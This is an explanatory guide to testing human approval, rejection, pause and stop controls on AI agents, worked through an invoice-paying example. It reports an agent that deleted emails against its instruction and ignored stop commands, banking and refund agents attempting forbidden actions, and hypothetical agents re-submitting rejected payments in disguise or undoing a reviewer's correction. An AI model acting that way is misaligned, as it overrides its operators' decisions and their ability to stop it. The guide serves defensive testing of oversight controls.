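# Testing human-in-the-loop controls for AI systems

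## The controls and what it means to test them

A human-in-the-loop control is a mechanism that lets a person decide on, change, take over or stop what an AI system does. The most familiar kind is a request for approval, in which the system prepares an action, shows it to a person and waits. These controls matter most for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as sending a message or making a payment, because an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes as including the ability to intervene and to reverse, override or disregard the system's output.

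Testing a control means finding out whether the person's decision determines what happens. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, an evaluation of oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how much mental effort it takes and how well the situation recovers, "not merely the presence of an approval widget".

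### An agent that pays invoices

Consider a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with the supplier records and sends payment orders to the bank. It works under three rules:

- It pays invoices of up to €5,000 alone, if the company already knows the supplier and the bank details have not changed.
- It needs a person's approval for any sum above €5,000, for a new supplier, and for changed bank details. An invoice for €300 from a new supplier therefore needs approval, and so does one for €5,000.01 from an old one.
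- It refers suspected duplicates to the finance team, whatever the sum.

When a rule calls for approval, the agent's payment becomes a proposal, meaning a requested action that is held until a person decides on it. The approval gate is the software that holds the proposal and releases it only after a valid decision. The reviewer is the person who approves, rejects or modifies the proposal, and the operator is the person who can pause, stop or take over the agent. In a small finance department, one employee may fill both roles, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) allows for this in its model of oversight.

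The company's rules follow a common logic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists grounds for interrupting an agent: the action is irreversible, it affects outside systems or other people, the agent's confidence is low, the cost is high, or the agent has not done this before in this context. A new supplier falls under the last of these, and a suspected duplicate falls under low confidence. The company is laxer than the guide on small sums, since the guide would have a person approve every purchase. Whoever wrote the €5,000 rule accepted a few small wrong payments in exchange for speed, which is defensible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes effective designs as matching the level of oversight to the stakes, with individual approval above a set value. It also says that people cannot approve each action once an agent plans and acts across a long task.

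### Seven controls

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes production agents that let a person inspect proposed actions, approve or reject them, correct them, or redirect the work. The remaining controls are pausing, handing over and stopping. For each control, a tester needs to specify what it should change and what it should leave unchanged.

| Control | Who starts it | What should change | What should not change |
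|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The reviewer, on a held proposal | The payment goes out, once | Payee, account and amount stay as the reviewer saw them; other proposals stay on hold |
| Rejection | The reviewer, on a held proposal | The proposal closes and the agent receives the refusal | No money moves, now or later under another label |
| Modification | The reviewer, on a held proposal | The corrected version replaces the original | Fields the reviewer did not touch; the company's rules, which apply to the new version too |
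| Escalation | The system, because a rule or its own uncertainty calls for it | The case reaches a named person or team, with the reason | The disputed invoice stays unpaid; unrelated invoices carry on |
| Pause | The operator | The agent starts no new actions | Its queue and records, so that work can resume without gaps or repeats |
| Handoff | The system or a person | Responsibility for an unfinished task moves, with its state and context | The facts of the task: what the company has paid and what it still owes |
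| Emergency stop | The operator | All activity ends, including queued and delegated work | The record of what happened; the stop itself, until a person lifts it |

Some of these controls are easy to confuse. In an escalation, the agent asks a person for a decision, while in a handoff it gives the person the work. If the agent suspects that an invoice is a duplicate, it escalates, and the finance team may answer "pay it" and leave the rest to the agent. If the finance team takes over the correspondence with the supplier, that is a handoff, and the agent must stop acting on the invoice. After a pause, the agent is expected to continue with the same queue. People use an emergency stop when they think something is wrong with the queue, the agent or both, so it must also halt work that the agent has already passed to other programs.

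A hurried tester leaves out the right-hand column. The tester can check in a minute that approving a €7,200 invoice pays it, but checking that the approval did not also release the €9,000 invoice waiting behind it requires a second invoice and some thought.

### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

People commonly use "human in the loop" for two different arrangements. In one, a person must approve each action before it happens. In the other, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. In its stricter sense of the term, a person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent, modify or override the result.

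The invoice agent has both a gate and a switch. The reviewer is the gate for the €7,200 invoice, and the operator at the dashboard is the switch for the €900 invoice, which the agent pays on its own.

The simplest way to tell whether a system really has a gate or a switch is to do nothing and see whether the payment goes through. It will go through only if the control is a switch. Baum and Laux find the same division between two adjacent levels of an older automation scale, where the person's causal role changes. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it before the computer goes ahead.

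Changing what happens at a timeout can turn an approval gate into a veto window without anyone noticing. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a software vendor's guide, contains sample code for approving expenses. The code waits up to seven days for a decision, and if none arrives, it reports an error and does not process the expense. If a developer changed the last step to process the expense anyway, the gate would become a seven-day veto window, but the approval screen would look the same.

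In Baum and Laux's view, an operator who watches without intervening can still be exercising real oversight, because they would have vetoed a bad output. But a tester cannot confirm this from a period without interventions. An operator who saw nothing wrong and one who was absent leave the same log, unless someone plants a bad output for them to catch.

### Four parts that can fail separately

Every one of the seven controls depends on four parts:

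- the trigger, the rule, signal or command that brings the control into play;
- the enforcement, the software that holds the action and carries out the person's decision;
- the person, who has to notice, judge and act;
- the effect on outside systems, here the bank and its ledger.

One incident shows the first two failing in turn. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, the inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation (shortened its history to fit the model's limited memory), and her instruction was lost. The trigger failed because the requirement to ask first had existed only as a sentence in the chat, and without it nothing could set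 off a request for confirmation. This diagnosis is hers alone, though it fits what she saw. The same instruction had been working well on her small trial inbox, so testing it there would not have revealed the problem.

Then the enforcement failed. Yue saw the deletions and sent three messages in three minutes telling the agent to stop, but the deletions continued. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she could not stop it until she killed all the processes on the host computer. She did her part, but there seems to have been no software to halt the agent when she told it to stop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues for putting authority outside natural language, in software-enforced permissions that specify which resources and operations are allowed, up to what value, and with whose approval. For the invoice agent, this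 means the €5,000 limit belongs in the approval gate, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions has the same weakness as Yue's instruction.

A case without any AI shows more clearly how the person in a control can fail. In April 2024 Citigroup meant to credit a customer's account with $280 and credited $81 trillion. Fortune (2025) reports that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it. The check came at the right moment, but the official's judgment was wrong. A third employee noticed the error 90 minutes after the credit was posted. No money left the bank, according to *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), and a spokesperson said that other controls would have stopped a payment of that size from going out.

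The effect can fail even when every earlier step works. Suppose the invoice agent sends the payment order to the bank when it creates the proposal, and its developers count on recalling the order if the reviewer says no. The reviewer studies a €12,000 invoice and rightly rejects it, and the screen shows "rejected", but the supplier already has the money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls this sort of interaction notification rather than control, because the agent asks only after committing an irreversible action. Putting two steps in the wrong order is enough to cause this failure.

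All of these systems could have passed a test in which someone pressed the button and watched the screen. Yue's use of a small inbox was in effect such a test.

### What it takes for a system to be controllable

Two of the four parts, enforcement and effect, are matters of engineering, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have given them a vocabulary. In ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification numbered TS 8200, controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so a piece of monitoring software can be one. The specification, which also has a clause on verification and validation, sets two conditions for controllability:

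1. The system can represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause a change of state.

Each condition is useless without the other. If the dashboard reads "paused" while the agent is still working through its queue, the operator has no reason to act. If the pause command does nothing, the operator can't stop the agent even when the dashboard correctly shows the runaway queue.

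A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control. It may be a function in the software, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. For the invoice agent, the control points include the reviewer's decision form, the pause command and the bank setting that withdraws the agent's right to send orders. The outcome in Yue's case depended on which control points worked (the computer's own process list did, but the chat window did not), so listing them is a sensible start to a test plan.

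Transfer of control is the change from one controller to another. In the specification's terms, one party releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement), possibly with a confirmation. The transfer does not itself include using those control points, so a handoff can go wrong before anyone makes a decision, if both the agent and the finance team control the invoice or neither does.

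The specification defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. In practice, this means the system is causing no unacceptable harm and people can recover from the current situation. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. ISO/IEC list interrupted communication, defects, resource limits and security problems among the causes. It is debatable whether Yue's agent was strictly out of control. She did stop it in the end, but arguably she controlled the computer and not the agent. For a test, it is enough to know that the stop she had planned to rely on was not available when she needed it.

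Another piece of practical advice is that each state should mean something to the business, last long enough for a test, be observable to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. A tester who cannot put the invoice agent into the state "order sent, bank has not yet confirmed" will find it hard to test a pause at that moment, which is when a pause is most likely to go wrong.

The specification describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for oversight. Even a perfectly controllable system is badly overseen if its reviewer approves everything.

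### Five kinds of test

Tests of these controls fall into five categories, each with its own question:

- **Functional:** does the control do what its specification requires, in every case it should cover?
- **Security:** can only an authorised person make the decision, and does it cover exactly the action that then takes place?
- **Safety:** does the intervention come soon enough to prevent harm, and does it leave a safe state behind?
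- **Reliability:** does the control work every time someone needs it, including under heavy load and after a fault?
- **Usability:** can people understand and operate it, and do they catch the proposals they ought to catch?

The categories match five of the nine product-quality characteristics in CEN's draft standard *Quality models for AI systems* (2025). Usability appears there under a newer name, "interaction capability", and safety is a fairly recent addition to the general software model behind the draft (ISO/IEC 2026, a related draft). The characteristics overlap. The CEN draft puts a user's ability to intervene in good time under interaction capability, but it puts an operator's ability to intervene in good time to prevent harm under security, where many engineers would have expected safety. The label on a test matters little as long as somebody asks all five questions, because answering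 one does not answer the others.

An operator might pause the invoice agent halfway through a batch of sixty orders. The agent starts no new payments, as specified, so the pause command passes the functional test. But nobody can tell which orders the bank has accepted, so the finance team can't resume the batch or pay by hand without risking double payments, and the command fails the safety test. The same command may work in a hundred trials under normal conditions but hang when the connection to the bank hangs, which is a reliability failure. It may also be three menus deep, where a new operator needs four minutes to find it.

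A system can also fail to operate as specified without being unsafe. ISO/IEC give the example of a lending system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted the credit risk. An approval gate that holds €4,000 invoices by mistake likewise fails its functional test and annoys suppliers, but it sends no money to the wrong place. If the gate is instead specified to release any payment that the reviewer has not answered within an hour, and it does so, it passes the functional test, but an unreviewed €80,000 payment can go to a new supplier while the reviewer is at lunch.

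## Setting pass and fail criteria

"A human must oversee payments" is a sensible policy, but no test can fail it. If a €9,000 payment goes out at night while every reviewer is asleep, one manager may call that a breach, and another may answer that somebody looks at the dashboard each morning. A requirement is testable when two people who watch the same test have to reach the same verdict. For the approval gate, that takes six pieces of information:

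| Part of the requirement | For the invoice agent's approval gate |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The sum exceeds €5,000, the supplier is new, or the bank details differ from the supplier record |
| Authorised person | A member of the finance team with approval rights, logged in under their own name |
| Permitted decisions | Approve, reject or modify |
| Time limit | Two working days, after which the proposal expires unpaid and the head of finance gets a notice |
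| Required effect | After an approval, the bank receives one order with the payee, account and amount the reviewer saw; after a rejection, it receives none |
| Evidence | The gate's record of who decided, when and on which version, together with the bank's ledger |

The time limit is easy to forget, but without it nobody has specified what happens to an unanswered proposal, and a developer will decide that by accident. Some controls also need a limit on how long they may take to take effect. If the agent sends an order every two seconds, an emergency stop that takes ten seconds lets through about five more, worth up to €25,000 in total if each is at the limit for unapproved payments. The company has to decide whether that is acceptable.

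Some requirements, such as "No payment follows a rejection," allow no exceptions, and one violation is enough to fail them. Others, such as "The pause command fails less than once in a hundred uses," set an acceptable failure rate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, has the tester set this rate before the test. A company that sets the rate after seeing three failures in forty trials is likely to decide that three in forty is acceptable.

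A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a control fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence level c is therefore 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). Srivastava calculates that, at 95% confidence, it takes 29 clean trials to bring this bound below 10%, 299 to bring it below 1% and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real operation, so it doesn't apply well to 30 successful clicks on "pause" in a quiet test room, which don't meet either assumption very well.

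### One check for each control and category

The table below gives one check for each of the seven controls in each of the five categories. The example company chose the figures itself. A seeded error is a deliberately wrong proposal that testers show reviewers to see whether they catch it. The software blocks seeded errors from taking effect.

| Control | Functional | Security | Safety | Reliability | Usability |
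|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Approving a €7,200 invoice pays it once, and the €9,000 invoice behind it stays on hold | The gate refuses an approval if the payee, account or amount has changed since the reviewer saw it | The order for a €12,000 invoice reaches the bank only after the approval | 300 approvals, some during a network fault, produce 300 orders, with none missing or doubled | From the screen alone, a reviewer can say who gets the money, how much, and why the payment needs approval |
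| Rejection | Rejecting a €12,000 invoice closes the proposal, and the ledger shows no payment | The invoice stays blocked if the agent submits it again in another form | Nothing the agent prepared for the payment, such as a new supplier record, stays in force | The rejection still holds after the gate restarts | Reviewers reject at least the agreed share of seeded errors |
| Modification | Correcting €8,400 to €4,800 pays €4,800 and alters no other field | A reviewer cannot raise a sum above their own approval limit | Nobody can pay the original version once the corrected one exists | When two reviewers edit one invoice at once, one version takes effect and both people learn which | The screen marks every changed field before the reviewer confirms |
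| Escalation | A suspected duplicate for €300 reaches the finance team together with the earlier invoice | Only the finance team can close the case; the agent cannot | The invoice stays unpaid if nobody answers | With 200 cases at once and the usual contact on leave, each case reaches a named person | The recipient can say which decision the agent needs, and by when |
| Pause | The agent starts no new payment, and on resuming continues with the same queue | Only an operator can resume the agent | A pause halfway through sixty orders leaves a correct list of those the bank has accepted | The command works while the bank connection hangs | A new operator finds and uses the command within 30 seconds, without help |
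| Handoff | The finance team receives the invoice, the correspondence and the sum already paid, and the agent stops acting on it | The agent's right to pay that invoice ends when the team takes over | At no moment can both the agent and the team pay the invoice | If the transfer breaks off midway, exactly one party is responsible for the invoice | Within five minutes, the new owner can say what the company has paid and what it owes |
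| Emergency stop | No order leaves afterwards, whether from the agent, its queue or a program it delegated to | The agent can neither disable nor lift the stop | The last order leaves within ten seconds, and staff can still pay urgent invoices by hand | The stop works when the agent's own server no longer responds | In a timed exercise, operators choose the stop over the pause when the queue itself is wrong |

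A full test plan would have several checks per cell, and some cells deserve more effort than others. ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), bases the choice of tests mainly on risk. The tester lists what could go wrong, estimates how bad and how likely each item is, ranks them, and picks a test or another remedy for each. The invoice company would first check that a rejected €12,000 invoice stays unpaid, then check whether the screen marks changed fields. The specification adds that treating one risk can increase another. If the company lowered its approval limit from €5,000 to €500, a reviewer would see more wrong payments but have less time for each.

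### Choosing the test oracle

Each check needs a test oracle, an independent source of truth for deciding whether the test passed. For anything that moves money, the oracle should be the bank's ledger. The agent's report is part of what is under test, and a language model can write "the payment has been cancelled" whether or not it cancelled anything. The dashboard is somewhat better, but it may only repeat what the gate last wrote in its own database, so it can show "rejected" when the supplier already has the money.

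Srivastava makes the same choice for an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. The agent's reply to the customer may look correct even when it has requested a refund above its limit, so the test counts the refunds that complete at the payment gateway. After the developers add an independent check on the server, the agent still requests forbidden refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts completes. A ledger would show only that no forbidden refund completed, so the tester also needs a log of the agent's requests. If the agent keeps requesting forbidden refunds, only the server check is preventing them.

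The ledger does not show who approved a payment, so the security checks also need the login system's records. Payments can also take time to appear in the ledger. A tester who checks one minute after a rejection will find no payment even if the order is in the bank's overnight batch, so the requirement should specify when to check, for example after the next settlement run. For seeded errors, the oracle is the tester's own list of which proposals were wrong.

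Testers should check permissions on the running system, not in its documentation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential allows it to write. Comparing the policy with the settings reveals the conflict, but testing is the only way to find out what the agent can actually do.

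### Simulation, staging and live drills

In a simulation, a program stands in for the bank. The tester can run thousands of payments overnight and cut the connection between "order sent" and "order confirmed", which is hard to arrange with a real bank. But the results apply to the real bank only where the simulation matches it. If the simulated bank recalls any order within an hour and the real one does not, late rejections will work in the test but fail in actual use.

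A staging environment is a copy of the deployed system, with the same gate and login software, connected to the bank's test service. It can show whether the parts work together and whether someone has mistyped the €5,000 limit. ISO/IEC distinguish successive test levels for single units, joined parts, the whole system and user acceptance, each typically with its own environment. The gate may correctly hold an invoice for €5,000.01 when tested alone, but pay approved invoices twice when connected to bank software that resends unanswered orders. Staging is a weaker test of permissions and of how reviewers behave. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials. Reviewers in staging know that no money is at stake.

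A live drill uses the running system, the people on duty and a payment the company can afford, such as €1 sent to another of its own accounts, listed in its records as a new supplier. It can show that a stop command reaches the bank and that the operator knows where the stop control is. The company cannot safely test its worst cases this way, and quarterly drills give only four trials a year. By the formula above, four drills without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 53%.

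A company therefore needs simulation to run many trials, staging to test the configuration, and drills to test the parts it cannot copy. Hsu and colleagues propose that testers record with every result how closely the test setting matched the real one, including its tools, data, permissions, response times and failure conditions, and any known differences. For example, a tester might write "stop tested in staging, bank replies in 50 milliseconds, real bank takes up to 8 seconds". Readers would then know that the test provides little evidence of how the stop would work when the bank replies slowly.

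### What the law and the standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article doesn't specify response times, catch rates or numbers of trials. Hsu and colleagues add that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. Testers can therefore take the list of abilities from the Act, but they have to set the figures themselves.

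The duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed the sections on high-risk systems, including Article 14. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). Annex III covers matters such as hiring, education and personal credit scoring, but not paying a company's suppliers, so the invoice company would probably be following Article 14 by choice.

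European standards are supposed to fill in the technical detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duties. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, which the German standards body published on 7 August 2026 with a public enquiry open until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A vendor who advertises compliance with "the European standard on human oversight" in autumn 2026 can only mean this draft. It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organizations in any sector. The European standards bodies had decided in October 2025 to speed up their AI standards, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary.

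Clause 9 of TS 8200, the international specification on controllability, separates verification from validation and divides verification into functional and non-functional testing. Functional testing usually means checking what a control does, and non-functional testing means checking how well it does it. Under those definitions, the first column of the 35-cell table is functional and the other four are non-functional.

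ISO/IEC define verification as confirming that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. The gate specified to release payments after an hour without a response would pass verification, but it would fail validation in a company that wants someone to look at large payments. Clause 9 also provides for retrospective validation.

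ISO/IEC TS 8200 sets three minimum conditions for effective control: the control works as intended, it acts through the correct set of control points, and its side effects are acceptable. A pause that also blocks the finance team's manual payments may work as intended but still have unacceptable side effects.

### Floors and the release decision

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the agent may run. Suppose it passes 34 of the 35 checks, or 97%. If the failed check is the one about rejected invoices, the agent pays suppliers even after a reviewer has rejected their invoices.

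Hsu and colleagues deal with this problem in the Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft from September 2026 by a group that includes members of the non-profit MLCommons. A Profile records a bounded claim, meaning a claim that an agent works reliably under stated conditions and only there. It has four parts: how much the agent does alone, in which setting it works, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For the invoice agent, the claim could read as follows:

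> The agent reliably handles invoices from the company's suppliers and asks for help when a rule requires it. It may read invoices, send payments of up to €5,000 to known suppliers with unchanged bank details, and send other payments after approval. It may not change supplier records, alter its own limits or pass its payment rights to another program. An approval gate, a payment limit at the bank and an emergency stop contain it.

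Each part can turn out false. The third sentence is false if the agent's credentials let it edit supplier records, even if it has never done so, and the last one is false if the bank limit is documented but nobody has switched it on. A claim also expires after a set period (one month in the draft's two worked examples), and material changes can end it sooner.

Floors are minimum results that the agent must reach whatever its other scores are. A failed safety floor blocks the Profile, however good the average performance. Hsu and colleagues keep the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and they want the floors set before the first run. The invoice company might choose these:

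- No payment that needs approval goes out without a valid decision.
- No payment follows a rejection.
- Nobody without approval rights can release a proposal.
- No order leaves more than ten seconds after an emergency stop.

The 30-second target for a new operator to find the pause command probably need not be a floor, since a result of 35 seconds calls for a better menu and perhaps a short delay. If every check is a floor, something will always be failing, and managers will get used to granting exceptions. A floor of zero violations also means little without the number of trials, because ten clean rejections would satisfy it just as three thousand would.

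The Profile also grades the evidence by who produced it. At Level 1, the company describes its agent from documents and settings, without any testing. At Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs the report. Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline level. If an outside firm has tested the invoice agent's controls but the company has only described the setting in which the agent works, the headline level is Level 1.

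Independent testing guards against a company running tests carelessly or reporting the results too favorably, but it gives less protection against a badly designed test. In the draft, the assessor uses the same testing tool as the company, so any scenario the tool lacks will be missing from both sets of tests.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents in drug development, bases the amount of evidence a use needs on its risk. The risk score is the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 to 10, multiplied by factors for reversibility, transparency and possible harm to patients. Outside medicine, the paper suggests a factor for harm in the field concerned. The invoice agent rates a 7 for autonomy because it carries out permitted actions within limits. Payments are hard to reverse, which gives a factor of 1.5, and a complete log would give a transparency factor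 of 1. The score is 10.5 before any factor for harm, already in the "high" class, which runs from 10 to 20.

VITAL's floor applies to that class, so a use that bears on a patient's eligibility for a trial counts as at least "high", even if the multiplication gives less. This floor determines how much testing is due, unlike the Profile's floors, which determine what the tests must find. VITAL also scores the risk before counting any controls, so a company can't lower the class by promising that a person will check the output. That rule is sound, since the tests are supposed to find out whether the check works. Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are illustrative, and a different set could move the invoice agent into another class.

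Srivastava's R-BED is the most explicit of the three about the decision. It records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision separately. It rates each important claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and an unresolved claim does not count as safe. The possible decisions are to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. R-BED credits human oversight only after a test with seeded errors at a realistic workload, and it treats the claim of oversight as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action.

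The invented refund agent shows how strict this is. The acceptable rate of forbidden refunds is 10%. In the first test, none of 25 attempts at a forbidden refund succeeds, but the upper bound on the rate is 13.7%, so the claim stays unresolved. (The example uses a two-sided interval, which is somewhat stricter than the formula above.) After the repair, none of 60 attempts succeeds and the bound falls to 6%, which supports the claim. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because there is no evidence from production-like conditions that the absolute ban on unauthorised refunds holds. The invoice company could also allow limited use. If the emergency stop missed its required minimum but the approval gate passed, the company could send every payment through the gate, including the small invoices the agent had been allowed to pay alone, while it repaired the stop.

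VITAL has come closest to practical use. Its developers drew on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts, and they applied the framework to four kinds of work in drug development, such as choosing trial sites. They present these applications as a demonstration of how the framework arrives at its requirements, which does not show whether the requirements catch faults. Nobody has yet tried the Agent Reliability Profile on real deployments. Hsu and colleagues write that "the next step is empirical", and they still want to learn whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about R-BED and has tested none of them. All three frameworks can help a company write down its criteria in an organized way, but there is no evidence yet that they lead to better release decisions than a careful list the company writes itself.

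## Functional tests of approval, rejection and modification

Many faults in an approval gate involve steps happening in the wrong order, such as a payment going out before the reviewer has decided. Testers can look for these faults systematically by first describing the gate as a state machine, which lists the conditions a proposal can be in and the steps allowed between them.

### The gate as a state machine

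| State | What it means for an invoice | States that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has submitted the payment, but no reviewer can see it yet | Waiting |
| Waiting | A reviewer can decide on it | Approved, rejected, modified, expired |
| Modified | A reviewer has saved a corrected version, and the gate is checking it against the company's rules | Approved, waiting |
| Approved | A valid decision exists, and the order is on its way to the bank | Executed, failed |
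| Executed | The bank has carried out the order | None |
| Rejected | A reviewer has refused the payment | None |
| Expired | Nobody decided within two working days | None |
| Failed | The bank has refused the order | None |

Invoices that need no approval never enter this table, because the gate passes them straight to the bank. To let the gate retry a payment that the bank had refused, the company would need to add a step from "failed" back to "approved" and test it.

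The table allows nine steps, and the tester should see each happen at least once. Eight states make 56 ordered pairs, so the other 47 steps are forbidden, and 28 of those start from one of the four final states. To test a forbidden step, the tester tries to cause it, for example by approving a rejected invoice, editing an expired one or rejecting one that the bank has paid. The buttons usually disappear after a decision, so the tester has to send some of these commands directly to the gate's programming interface.

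The most important forbidden steps go straight from "proposed" or "waiting" to "executed", because they are payments that nobody approved. The tester should try them on every route by which money can leave the company. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration banking agent with a correct and well-tested authorization check for deposit accounts. Its loan, brokerage and client-record services, added later, never called that check. In 72 test prompts, the agent did something forbidden 8% of the time. A stricter prompt lowered this to 6%, and a single rule covering all the services lowered it to zero. If the invoice company later lets its agent pay by company card, the gate could pass every invoice test while card payments bypassed it.

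Some products document their own state machine. Apache Airflow, open-source software that runs chains of tasks in a set order, lets a person review what an AI agent has written. According to Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators*, the software accepts a decision only while the session is "pending review", and "approved" and "rejected" are final. A forbidden command should also produce a visible refusal. If a gate silently ignored a late rejection of a payment, the reviewer would wrongly believe they had stopped it. Kestra, another program for running chains of tasks, returns a conflict error when someone tries to resume work that is not paused.

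### What each decision should do

**Approval** should release exactly one payment. A good test puts three similar invoices from the same supplier in the queue, approves the middle one, and checks that the ledger shows one payment and that the other two invoices are still waiting. The invoices should be similar because a gate that looks them up by supplier name instead of a unique number may release all three. The tester then approves another invoice with a double click on a slow connection, which should also produce only one payment. The agent should receive confirmation of each payment, or it may treat the invoice as unpaid and submit it again. The reliability tests cover duplicates after a crash, and the security tests cover changes to an invoice between the decision and the payment.

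**Rejection** should leave no side effects, and a tester can confirm this only by checking everything downstream of the gate, not just the ledger. In Apache Airflow's approval component, a rejection by default skips only the tasks directly after the approval. Later tasks follow their own rules about when to run, unless the developer chooses an option that skips them all. Suppose a task that emails the supplier "your payment is on its way" comes two steps after the approval and runs regardless of what happened before it. After a rejection, the supplier would still get the email, although no money had moved.

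The same component marks a rejected task as successful because it has done its job of collecting an answer. Airflow's developers reasonably discourage the option that turns a rejection into a failure, but this means a tester can conclude from "success" in the task list only that an answer came in.

The agent also has to receive the refusal in a form it can act on. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security framework for AI assistants that returns one specific error when it refuses an action and a different one when an operator has stopped the agent. This lets the agent's software distinguish a refused action from an order to stop everything, and the tester should check that the right error arrives in each case.

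The next test is slower. After a rejection, the tester lets the agent continue its normal work for a day and checks whether it makes the same request in other words, such as the same invoice with a new description or the same sum to the same supplier as an "advance payment". Language models vary from run to run, so one rejection isn't enough. Even after fifty rejections without a repeat, the upper bound on the repeat rate, at 95% confidence, is just under 6%. The test should also include a legitimate second request. If the supplier sends a corrected invoice, the agent ought to be able to propose it, with a reference to the earlier rejection.

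**Modification** can go wrong in more ways than approval or rejection. The gate has to process the edited values, check them against the company's rules again, and keep both versions with the name of the person who made the change. Cloudflare's sample code for expenses offers only approval and rejection, and a developer adding modification could easily miss the first two requirements. The code checks that the amount is above zero, waits for approval, then processes the values it checked at the start. If the developer only added an "edit amount" field to the approval screen, the code would still process the original amount. If the developer fixed that but left the check where it was, a reviewer could enter a negative amount and the code wouldn't catch it.

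The second check also matters for the company's own rules. Suppose a reviewer corrects the account number on a €7,200 invoice. The original needed approval only because of its amount, but the corrected version also has bank details that differ from the supplier record. If the company wants a second person to confirm such changes, the gate must return the proposal to "waiting" instead of treating the edit as an approval.

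When a reviewer edits an action, the agent also needs the new values. If a reviewer corrects an €8,400 invoice to €4,800 and the agent's records still show €8,400, the agent may conclude that €3,600 remains unpaid. A payment of €3,600 to a known supplier needs no approval, so the agent could pay it and undo the correction without any reviewer seeing it. The tester should leave the agent running after the edit and check the ledger again the next day.

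At some gates, the reviewer asks the agent for a new version instead of editing the old one. In Airflow's agent review, the reviewer sees at most five versions by default, and the task fails if the reviewer asks for changes to the fifth. The tester should request changes to the fourth version, which should produce a fifth, and then to the fifth, which should fail the task. The tester should also try to approve while the agent is still rewriting, when the software is supposed to accept no decision.

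### The decision table

A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the expected result of each. In the table below, the supplier is known and the bank details are unchanged unless otherwise noted.

| Situation | Final state | Bank's ledger | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000.00, so no rule applies | None; the gate creates no proposal | One order | The agent gets confirmation |
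| €7,200, approved in time | Executed | One order for €7,200 | The agent gets confirmation |
| €7,200, approved twice | Executed | One order for €7,200 | The second click brings up "already approved" |
| €7,200, approved, but the bank refuses the order | Failed | No completed payment | Reviewer and agent get the bank's reason |
| €12,000, rejected | Rejected | No order | The agent gets the refusal |
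| €8,400, corrected to €4,800 | Executed | One order for €4,800 | The agent learns the new amount and that nothing more is due |
| €7,200, account number edited | Waiting, until a second reviewer decides | No order yet | The second reviewer sees both versions |
| €7,200, no answer for two working days | Expired | No order | The head of finance gets a notice, and the agent learns that the proposal has expired |
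| €7,200, approved after expiry | Expired | No order | The reviewer learns that the approval came too late |
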